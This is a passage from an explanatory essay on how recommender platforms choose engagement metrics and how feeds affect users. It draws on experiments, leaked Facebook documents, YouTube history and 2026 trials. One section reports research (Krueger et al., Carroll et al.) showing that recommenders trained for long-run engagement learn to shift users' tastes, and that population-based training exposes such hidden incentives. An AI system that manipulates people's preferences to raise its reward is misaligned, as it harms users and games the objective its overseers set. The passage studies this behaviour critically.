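If impulse distorts behaviour, data from hurried choices should be more distorted. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this on people's tendency to favour members of their own group. In the lab, participants picked four films from a list, each with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a race and gender. The economists assigned the names at random, so they carried no information about the films. Half the design varied time pressure. Some participants got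 five minutes and a clock that counted milliseconds, and others got fifteen minutes and a calm clock.

In the first experiment, with 981 people, unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the person recommending it belonged to their own group, and hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. The economists then trained a small recommender system on each set of choices. The system trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

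The results were less clear in the second experiment, with 753 white men. Their choices favoured their own group by 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, but neither figure was statistically significant. The recommenders still favoured the men's own group, by 1.9 places after training on unhurried choices and by 3.3 after training on hurried ones. The economists explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and makes a faint pattern visible, and that ranking can then magnify the pattern. The human choices in this experiment, however, do not support the idea that haste makes people more biased.

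Agan and colleagues also looked for the pattern on Facebook. Its News Feed learns from quick reactions to friends' posts, while its "People You May Know" feature learns from decisions about whom to befriend, which users say they make more carefully. Interviewers watched 662 American users open their feeds and asked them to rate how much they wanted to see each friend's post. Posts that users rated higher tended to rank higher, but at the same level of stated interest, Facebook ranked posts by friends of another race lower. Posts by same-race friends in the bottom quarter of users' ratings appeared nearly as high as posts by friends of another race in the next quarter up. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. The economists found the same contrast between the two features in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

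The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how much thought users put into their choices, so this comparison can't show that haste is the cause. The Twitter audit also found that ranking by stated preference made feeds more politically one-sided, whereas on Facebook stated interest was less biased by race than the ranking was. Milli and her co-authors suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case slowing people down won't remove it.

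Lerman builds a general theory on the same distinction. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean a mismatch between recommenders' skill at predicting observable behaviour and the human goals those predictions should serve. Reactive responses are frequent and similar from person to person, so systems that learn from behaviour will predict them better than considered ones. Her theory also covers feedback between users and algorithms, and the large-scale social effects of that feedback. Her argument implies that collecting more data on the same reactions won't fix the mismatch, and that more accurate prediction could make it worse.

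Lerman presents no new data, and her argument is stronger against some objectives than others. Companies can give rare, effortful actions more weight than quick ones, as X does with copying a link. But effortful actions aren't always reflective, since writing a furious reply takes much more work than tapping a heart.

### Using a platform one would rather be without

A person can use a platform with full self-control and still wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this with college students, using real money, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The averages were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude that the apps were worth at least that much to their users.

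The economists then asked about a month in which other students would deactivate as well. The average user was willing to pay $28 to have everyone, herself included, off TikTok, and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. The two sets of answers are consistent because being the only one to leave means missing jokes, plans and gossip, and part of the app's value to a student is avoiding that loss. The standard valuation counts avoiding the loss as a benefit of the product, even though the product also creates the loss.

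In Kleinberg's model, a user acting on her reflective preferences would stay away from a platform that made her worse off, but in a collective trap those preferences lead her to log in. Neither viewing time nor a survey about individual posts would reveal the problem, because she may like what she sees. A month-long study of students can't establish what whole societies would prefer, but the result is evidence of a harm that comes from the network. A better ranking might make the app more pleasant and still leave people unable to quit unless others do too.

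### Which preferences should count

If behaviour is a poor guide, designers need another standard to judge it by. The simplest is to ask people what they want. But people tire of survey questions, answer according to the wording, and may give answers that make them look good. Participants in the Facebook study, for example, might have exaggerated their interest in posts by friends of another race. Agan and her co-authors reply that participants hadn't been told the study was about race, and that the same exaggeration should have produced an apparent bias in friend suggestions too, but they found none. They concede that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain.

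A sincere answer may still be ill-informed. The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned with great care. By this standard, a user who asks for more videos about a miracle diet doesn't really want them if she would lose interest on learning that the diet doesn't work. But no one can observe what she would want under those conditions, so someone has to guess, and the guess will tend to reflect that person's own opinions about diets.

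The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described second-order desires, or wants about wants. His unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Many people feel a milder version of this about their phones. The closest experimental test comes from Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one recommender to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The recommender trained on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for instance, while the one trained on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a celebrity paternity scandal.

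In the main experiment, new participants reacted to 42 articles and received a recommendation from among the other ten. The comparison covers the 2,504 cases where the two recommenders suggested different articles. Of the people who got the "actual" suggestion, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% for the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the article recommended to them. On seven-point scales, readers of the "actual" article enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52). Readers of the "ideal" article felt more strongly that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time had been well spent (4.26 against 3.87). They also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

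The experiment shows that software can learn what people aspire to read and that the trade-off with clicks is measurable. It is less clear whether the readers really were better off, because one article is very little reading and asking people if they feel "better off" encourages the same earnest frame of mind as asking what they would ideally read. Ideals can also come from other people's expectations. Someone who feels she ought to read about pensions may be repeating what her parents told her, and her enjoyment of gossip may be just as much her own preference.

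Khambatta and colleagues' results also have different implications under the main theories of wellbeing. If wellbeing consists of pleasure, the enjoyment scores suggest that the scandal article is better for the reader, at least while they are reading it. If it consists of getting what one wants, the better article depends on which wants count. A third family of theories lists things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge and friendship. A designer who followed one of these theories could rank the finance article first even for a reader who did not aspire to read it.

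In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case relevant to any system that can create the wants it satisfies. He imagines offering to make someone addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure, with a free lifetime supply. Every morning she will wake with an intense desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. If each satisfied desire makes a life better, the addiction makes hers much better. Parfit thought almost everyone would refuse the offer, and concluded that preferences about one's life as a whole should count for more. A feed that optimises each click similarly adds up small satisfactions. Comparing how much time users want to spend on a platform with how much they do spend comes closer to Parfit's standard. Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest this comparison as a measure of temptation, but warn against minimising the difference, because someone who never opens the app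 has no regrets about using it but also gets no benefit from it.

Any of these standards can lead a platform to withhold something a user would have clicked on, which opens it to accusations of paternalism. The accusation is strongest when a company substitutes its own idea of a good life for the user's. Khambatta and his co-authors answer that their system serves each person's own ideals, so no official has to decide what is best for everyone. That answer is only partly convincing, because the researchers chose the question that defined an ideal, and their model inferred each reader's aspirations from a few dozen reactions without telling her.

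Ranking by clicks isn't neutral either, because it favors whichever of a person's wishes she acts on fastest. Overriding that ranking is easier to defend when she has asked for it and can cancel it, as with an alarm clock she sets at night and resents in the morning. However, few people will bother to adjust a feed.

Even a perfect account of what each user wants for herself would leave out how her feed affects other people. Participants in the Twitter audit, asked to choose for themselves, kept the tweets that attacked their opponents. A platform that reduced such attacks when its users, on reflection, wanted to see them would have to justify this by the interests of the people attacked, or of the public, rather than the users' own good.

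## How companies choose the metrics they optimise

Whether a platform serves its users' considered wishes, or anyone else's interests, depends on how its managers approve changes. At a large company, many teams propose changes to the ranking, notifications, layout and settings, and managers judge each one by a few main metrics from an A/B test.

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can therefore refer to several stages of this process. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four. The paper came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, and its authors include LinkedIn and Pinterest staff.

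| Level | What staff use it for | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily users, revenue |
| Holdback objective | Judging a team's work over 6 to 12 months, against users who didn't get its new features | Change in daily users |
| Launch objective | Deciding whether to ship a change, after a test of one or two weeks | Change in clicks or posts viewed |
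| Value function | Scoring each post | Predicted click |

The weighted sum of predicted actions belongs in the bottom row. The headline metric in the top row is often retention, which measures whether people choose to come back, for example by counting daily users or visits.

### How testing selects for engagement

Suppose a company tests a hundred changes in a year, none of them designed to increase visits. By chance, half raise visits by 0.1% each and half lower them by the same amount. If managers ship only the fifty changes that raised visits, visits will be about 5% higher by the end of the year. The product will also contain more of whatever those changes had in common, whether better recommendations or more insistent notifications.

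The same process can stop changes that have nothing to do with ranking. In August 2026 George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified in a federal trial in Oakland, where four states accuse Meta of designing features that addict children. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Volichenko's team wanted to turn on Instagram's "take a break" reminder automatically for younger teenagers, since people rarely turn on such features themselves, but didn't get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products. This is one former employee's account of a decision that wouldn't appear in a published ranking formula.

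A/B tests are also much better at detecting gains in visits than losses in well-being. A standard rule of thumb is that a test needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400 survey answers per group, and an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. Platforms record every user's visits without a survey, so a test with a million users in each group can detect a change in visits of 0.004 standard deviations. A small harm to well-being will therefore usually look like no effect, while an equally small gain in visits counts as a success. Averages can also hide harm to a minority, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth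 of them.

Some effects of a change appear only after its launch test has ended. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality rules, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The first month's results alone would have suggested that the quality rules were bad for business.

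### YouTube's move from views to watch time

In 2012, YouTube switched from optimising for clicks to optimising for viewing time, accepting an immediate fall in views, its most visible metric. It told video makers that it would favour videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Making a video longer would not help if viewers got bored and left. YouTube started with suggested videos in March and later extended the change to search, as it announced on its blog.

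When YouTube began optimising for viewing time, views immediately dropped by 20%, according to a 2021 post on the company's blog by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering. Managers kept the change because they thought viewing time was a better sign of value, but they also had commercial reasons. The 2012 announcement said that more viewing meant more revenue for video makers, and it compared YouTube's 4 billion hours a month with the several hours of television that an average household watched every day. YouTube also set itself a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours a day by 2016, roughly seven and a half times the 2012 figure, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026).

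Goodrow concedes that some viewing time is worth less, such as when he stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. Its engineers use a model to predict the missing ratings, and they keep some real ratings out of the training data to check the model's accuracy. YouTube also overrides satisfaction in some cases. Goodrow writes that a viewer may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them.

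It is hard to tell how much difference the surveys made. Goodrow lists them alongside clicks, viewing time, shares and likes, without giving weights. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube wouldn't disclose whether it had abandoned watch time as a metric, and the Mozilla Foundation argues that the company still puts engagement ahead of well-being. In February 2026 Goodrow told a Los Angeles jury that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time". He said the company regards endless scrolling as a failure because viewers should find what they want quickly. But a viewer who finds a video quickly may still stay for hours.

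### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice the company was making for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site.

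Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in leaked internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The company's answer was a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
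| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook gave a substantial comment as many points as thirty likes. Multipliers raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. KVIA reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries to help set the weights. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the kind of interaction, which supports the multipliers better than it supports the thirty-to-one ratio.

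By the company's own measures, the change worked. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more daily users. The evidence on users' experience was mixed. Many people told Facebook's researchers that summer that their feeds had got worse, although a separate internal test found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. Any average gain in well-being, the stated purpose of the change, was probably smaller than that.

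Facebook's data scientists warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. Reducing this component of MSI for political and health posts cut the spread of false content in tests, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

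Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the ranking for all polarization, but the data scientists had made a narrower claim about which posts it spread. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

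### The angry reaction

Facebook took three years to stop rewarding posts for making people angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the process through internal documents. In 2017 the ranking counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. One employee warned early on that this could favour spam and clickbait. Facebook lowered the value to four likes in 2018, and the next year its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving different emotions different values, but managers declined. Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020, then in September of that year set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

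Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to one internal document their activity on Facebook didn't change. Reason objects that coverage of the story neglected the "love" reaction, which had the same weight and which people used about 25 times as often (11 billion clicks a week against 429 million). This is a good reason to doubt that Facebook's formula rewarded anger above all else. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from likes, loves and angry faces combined. But a small share of the total can still decide how particular posts rank, and angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts. Their small share may also explain why removing them from the formula didn't reduce activity.

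Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts it predicted users would rate as bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that users then saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. The team next tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and the company approved it. A spokesman said that Facebook never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

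The lost visits don't prove that users wanted those posts. In Facebook's experiment with fewer quality rules, activity first rose and later fell, so an early loss from stricter rules might have reversed too. Facebook dropped the stronger version after early tests, so it's unclear whether that would have happened. The survey question wasn't entirely neutral either. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former employees have claimed that the company chose it because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

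### Goodhart's law and the one-character comment

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Comments on Facebook are an example. Writing a comment takes some effort, so before 2018 a post with many comments had probably started a conversation. Once comments earned a post many points, people could promote a post without any conversation by commenting "yes" or a full stop, and each of these comments counted as much as fifteen likes. Facebook stopped counting single-character comments in 2020.

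Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. Comments can come from friends catching up or from strangers quarrelling. If most comments in a random sample of posts came from friends, the number of comments would be a decent guide to meaningful contact. But a ranking system selects the posts likely to get the most comments, and a quarrel can go on much longer than a round of congratulations. The posts at the top of the feed will then differ from the ordinary posts on which the measure looked sound. Ignoring one-character comments removes one way to inflate the count, but it doesn't stop the ranking from favouring quarrels.

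### Time-spent goals in the 2026 trials

Documents disclosed in this year's trials concern an older metric, time spent. In a deposition for a case in New Mexico, quoted by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg conceded that time had been "one of the major engagement goals" but said that Meta had switched its focus to other metrics at some point in 2017. He had set targets in emails from 2014 and 2015 to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, according to Eastern Eye's *Zuckerberg denies targeting teens*. *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* (Block and Sulkin, 2026) reports that Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, once made teenagers' total time on the app a company goal.

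The parties disagree about the years since. At the Los Angeles trial in February, the plaintiff's lawyer Mark Lanier showed jurors a 2022 list of "milestones" in which Instagram's average daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg called time a "proxy" for whether people find the product valuable, and distinguished tracking it from telling a team to increase it. KQ2 reports that Lanier also produced a document in which Mosseri wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Mosseri was writing about Reels, which Instagram launched in 2020, so he wrote it after the policy change that Zuckerberg described. Zuckerberg replied that the company was measuring its progress against a competitor.

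His distinction is real, since managers can forecast a number without rewarding anyone for raising it. But if executives compare minutes with TikTok's, a team will find it harder to argue for a proposal that would reduce them. Volichenko's testimony about the break reminder suggests that this happened. Lanier asked Zuckerberg whether people might also use something more because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said that could be true but didn't think it applied to Instagram. Kleinberg's model shows that the length of visits can't settle that question.

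### How much choice an advertising company has

Companies that sell advertising need people to keep coming back, but they can choose among many ways of achieving this. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, a lawyer and an economist at the University of Mannheim, list fifteen objectives that could lead a platform away from the recommendations an independent adviser would give:

| Group | Objectives |
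|---|---|
| Immediate value | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users depend on the company's other products; protecting its position as a gateway |
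| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

Franck and Peitz classify creating advertising space as immediate value and retention as future value. A company funded by advertising can therefore give up some viewing today if it expects people to return more often later. Subscription services also need retention, so dropping advertisements wouldn't remove the incentive to keep users coming back. Outsiders can't easily infer a company's motive from its feed, because a single decision can serve several objectives. Demoting clickbait, for example, may keep users, please advertisers and make the platform safer.

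Cunningham and colleagues describe when platforms benefit from using signals other than engagement. Using scores for the quality of a post often raises long-term retention, because people click on some things that later put them off the platform. The benefit can take months to appear. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Goodrow, apparently describing the same test, reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months and doesn't mention the initial drop.

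The case for surveys is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but other models did not, depending on the wording of the question and the definition of retention. The paper's abstract says that surveys can increase retention, but its authors know of no clear public evidence for this. Dropping predicted engagement altogether seems to reduce use of a platform. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

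Advertisers sometimes favour restraint too. Goodrow writes that many of them refuse to appear beside borderline videos (ones that come close to breaking YouTube's rules), so each view of one loses the company money. At the Los Angeles trial Zuckerberg denied that Meta makes more money by maximising time, and said that teenagers bring in less than 1% of its advertising revenue. That figure doesn't measure what they are worth to Meta as adults. According to an internal document from 2018, quoted in WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), to win teenagers the company had to bring them in even younger.

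Legal pressure may also change what managers will accept. Volichenko's team couldn't get the break reminder approved as a default in 2022 or 2023. It became the default for teenagers after Instagram introduced separate teen accounts in 2024, the year after twenty-nine states sued Meta. Instagram still depended on advertising at the time, and Ortutay doesn't report why the company changed its mind.

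## How users and creators change in response to the ranking

A launch test shows how people respond to a ranking over a week or two. Over longer periods, the ranking may also change the people themselves and the posts that creators make for them.

A recommender learns from data it helped to produce. It shows a user some items and logs what she does with them, and engineers retrain the model on the log, which contains no reactions to anything the system didn't show. Suppose a new user likes cooking and football equally, but happens to get three good cooking videos and one dull match in her first session. The model now predicts that she prefers cooking and shows her more of it, so most of her next hundred reactions are to cooking videos. These reactions make its estimate of her interest in cooking precise, but its estimate for football stays poor.

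When a football fan's feed narrows to cooking videos, her tastes may stay the same, and she would still watch a good match if one appeared. But months of cooking videos might also make her lose interest in football. Her viewing log could look much the same in both cases. A company can reverse the narrowing by adding variety to the feed, but a change in her tastes may persist even then.

Individual stories rarely show whether a feed created a concern or reinforced an existing one. In August 2026 the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun described a 16-year-old who had started watching short videos to relieve stress from school. After watching some about dieting, she compared herself with the influencers in them, skipped lunches and spent large sums on diet supplements. She said she had thought she was choosing what to watch, until she found she couldn't stop. The feed may have caused her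 worry about her weight, or it may have worsened a worry she already had.

### What a system can gain by changing its users

If engineers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, its score can improve because it makes better predictions or because its users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave.

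A recommender system that optimises only for the next response gains nothing from changing users' tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that systems that optimise engagement over a longer period can gain from it. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them engage more.

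Suppose a user watches half of the varied videos she is offered. If the system instead offers her ten videos about one celebrity, she watches only four, but she becomes a fan and afterwards watches 70% of such videos. Out of a hundred videos, she would watch 50 if they were varied and 67 if they were about the celebrity (4 + 0.7 × 90). A system that maximizes immediate views would choose varied videos, because she watches 50% of them and at first only 40% of the celebrity videos. A system rewarded for total views would choose the celebrity videos and so change her tastes, even though no engineer told it to.

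Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it weren't there, and they tested whether a change in training could expose one. In one test, a program chose repeatedly between two moves, one of which gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should always have taken the half point, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did. They then added an outer stage of training that ran many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting programs gave up the half point for the larger gain later. Copies that did this tended to have higher scores when the outer stage compared them.

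The researchers found a similar pattern on a simulated news site, where each recommendation increased readers' interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With the outer stage, predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Krueger and his co-authors built this influence into the simulation, so it can't show how much real readers change, but it does show that a new training method can increase the change even when performance is measured the same way.

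Companies test changes to their rankings and keep the ones that bring users back more often. If some of these changes work by making people's tastes narrower or stronger, managers could select them without knowing they have this effect, even when the ranking model optimizes only for the next click.

### Forecasting a shift in preferences

Carroll and colleagues propose that engineers estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before launching it. The researchers represent a user's current preferences and each item as lists of numbers, and calculate the item's value to the user from the two lists, the same way X matches posts to a person's history. They assume a formula for users' choices that makes higher-value items more likely to be picked.

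They then train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to infer the preferences that best explain what each user picked next. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the network estimates a user's current preferences, the recommender proposes some items, and a simulated user picks one. The program adds this choice to the history and repeats the cycle.

The engineers also need a way to tell which changes are bad. Carroll and his co-authors avoid defining bad changes and instead name two reference points they consider fairly safe: the preferences the user started with, and those she would have developed on a feed of random items. They train the recommender to maximise a sum of three terms:

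engagement under her current preferences + engagement the same items would have had under her initial preferences + engagement they would have had under her random-feed preferences

A system that turns a football fan into a celebrity fan does well on the first term and badly on the other two.

All the tests used simulated users. The researchers also designed the simulation so that people with certain tastes chose less randomly, which gave a long-run system a reason to move users towards those tastes. When the recommenders trained directly on these users, the average results were:

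| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run, trained on all three terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-run system got the most engagement, but what users watched was worth nothing judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

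A company can't observe preferences directly, so it would have to train and evaluate its system on the network's forecasts. When this was done, the forecasts still ranked the safer system first, but they put the ordinary long-run system's sum at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. An engineer who relied on them would have underestimated the damage.

The safer system also loses more engagement than the researchers suggest. They call the loss slight, but engagement falls by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than under the short-sighted system. Managers who turned down a break reminder because of its effect on core metrics would be unlikely to accept that. The method can also penalise welcome changes, such as developing a love of jazz after a good recommendation. Carroll and his co-authors accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that nobody would want a system that kept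 tastes fixed. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice.

### Rabbit holes on YouTube

Public debate has focused on a more specific fear, that YouTube gradually leads people towards political extremism. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a filter bubble, where recommendations resemble what the user already watches, from a rabbit hole, where they also become more extreme over time.

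Recording what YouTube recommends to a bot doesn't show what a person would have watched without the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison designed to estimate this. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the user's history, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three each followed a different fixed rule, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

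On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and the bots' viewing didn't become more extreme over time. In another experiment, bots with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

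This is good evidence that following YouTube's suggestions in early 2023 didn't, on average, push people beyond what they were already choosing. It is weaker evidence of where those choices came from, because real users had made them while looking at YouTube's recommendations, possibly after years of doing so. The method attributes the whole difference between their viewing and the bots' to the users' own preferences.

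Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded what people saw as well as what they watched. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that logged their viewing and YouTube's recommendations. The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. They then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time:

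| Condition added | Video visits | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most viewing of these channels came from a small, committed group. Some 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and people who subscribed to at least one such channel made up 85% of the views. Hostility towards women, measured in a 2018 survey, predicted how much time people spent on both kinds of channel.

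Under the strict definition, a person who followed a recommendation to a channel in 2018, subscribed and has watched it ever since counts as a willing subscriber, which leaves out the recommendation's role. Chen and her co-authors acknowledge that susceptible people may have been radicalised before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, and they treat their figures as a lower bound. Although 3% of participants is a small share, the same share of YouTube's whole audience would be a great many people.

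Other audits seem to contradict these results. Liu and colleagues report that Haroon and his colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, although extremity rose only slightly along a chain of recommendations. The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Haroon's team compared recommendations across accounts with different political leanings, while Hosseinmardi's compared recommendations with what the same user watched anyway. A far-right viewer's recommendations can be more extreme than other people's and still milder than the videos she chooses herself.

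None of these audits measured whether anyone's opinions changed. Liu and her co-authors measured this in four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

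The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives watched by 12. Opinions barely changed, and nearly all the effects on them were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions on policy were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people had to watch a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Those whose videos became steadily more extreme changed their opinions no more than those whose videos stayed at the same level.

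An average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over months, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people. The difference between two and three videos out of four is also modest. And someone could come to want much more partisan content without changing her mind about the minimum wage or any other policy. Carroll's method is meant to forecast this change in taste.

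### How TikTok's feed responds to an interest

On TikTok, the feed depends much less on subscriptions and searches. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues gave bots an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model read each video's description and hashtags. If they matched the bot's interest, the bot watched the video again, liked it and followed its creator.

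The bots' TikTok feeds began to favour the chosen subject after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos and 52% of the food bots' matched their interest. The more the feed favoured a bot's interest, the fewer new hashtags the bot encountered. In the researchers' model of the later feed, bots that treated the two subjects alike got roughly 49% gaming videos and 18% food videos. This suggests that a feed reflects more than its user's choices, although part of the gap may come from how much material TikTok had on each subject.

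These figures measure only exposure, since a bot programmed to like gaming has no tastes to change. They are also probably higher than they would be for a typical person, because few people reward every relevant video in three ways. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) cites an earlier study that used real people's data as well as bots and found that only 30–50% of videos were personalised to the user's interests and behaviour. The 2025 paper also warns that findings from such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

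Newer designs address some of these weaknesses. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gives accounts a stance on a divisive topic by searching for videos about it, then tracks their feeds for 15 days. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) copies accounts in TikTok's mobile app so researchers can compare accounts with the same history after they use different feed controls. Such designs could also help test regulators' claims. For example, Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's personalised recommendations and autoplay in February 2026.

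### What creators learn to make

Most of these studies hold the supply of videos fixed. But creators pay attention to which videos succeed, so changing the ranking can change which videos are available to recommend.

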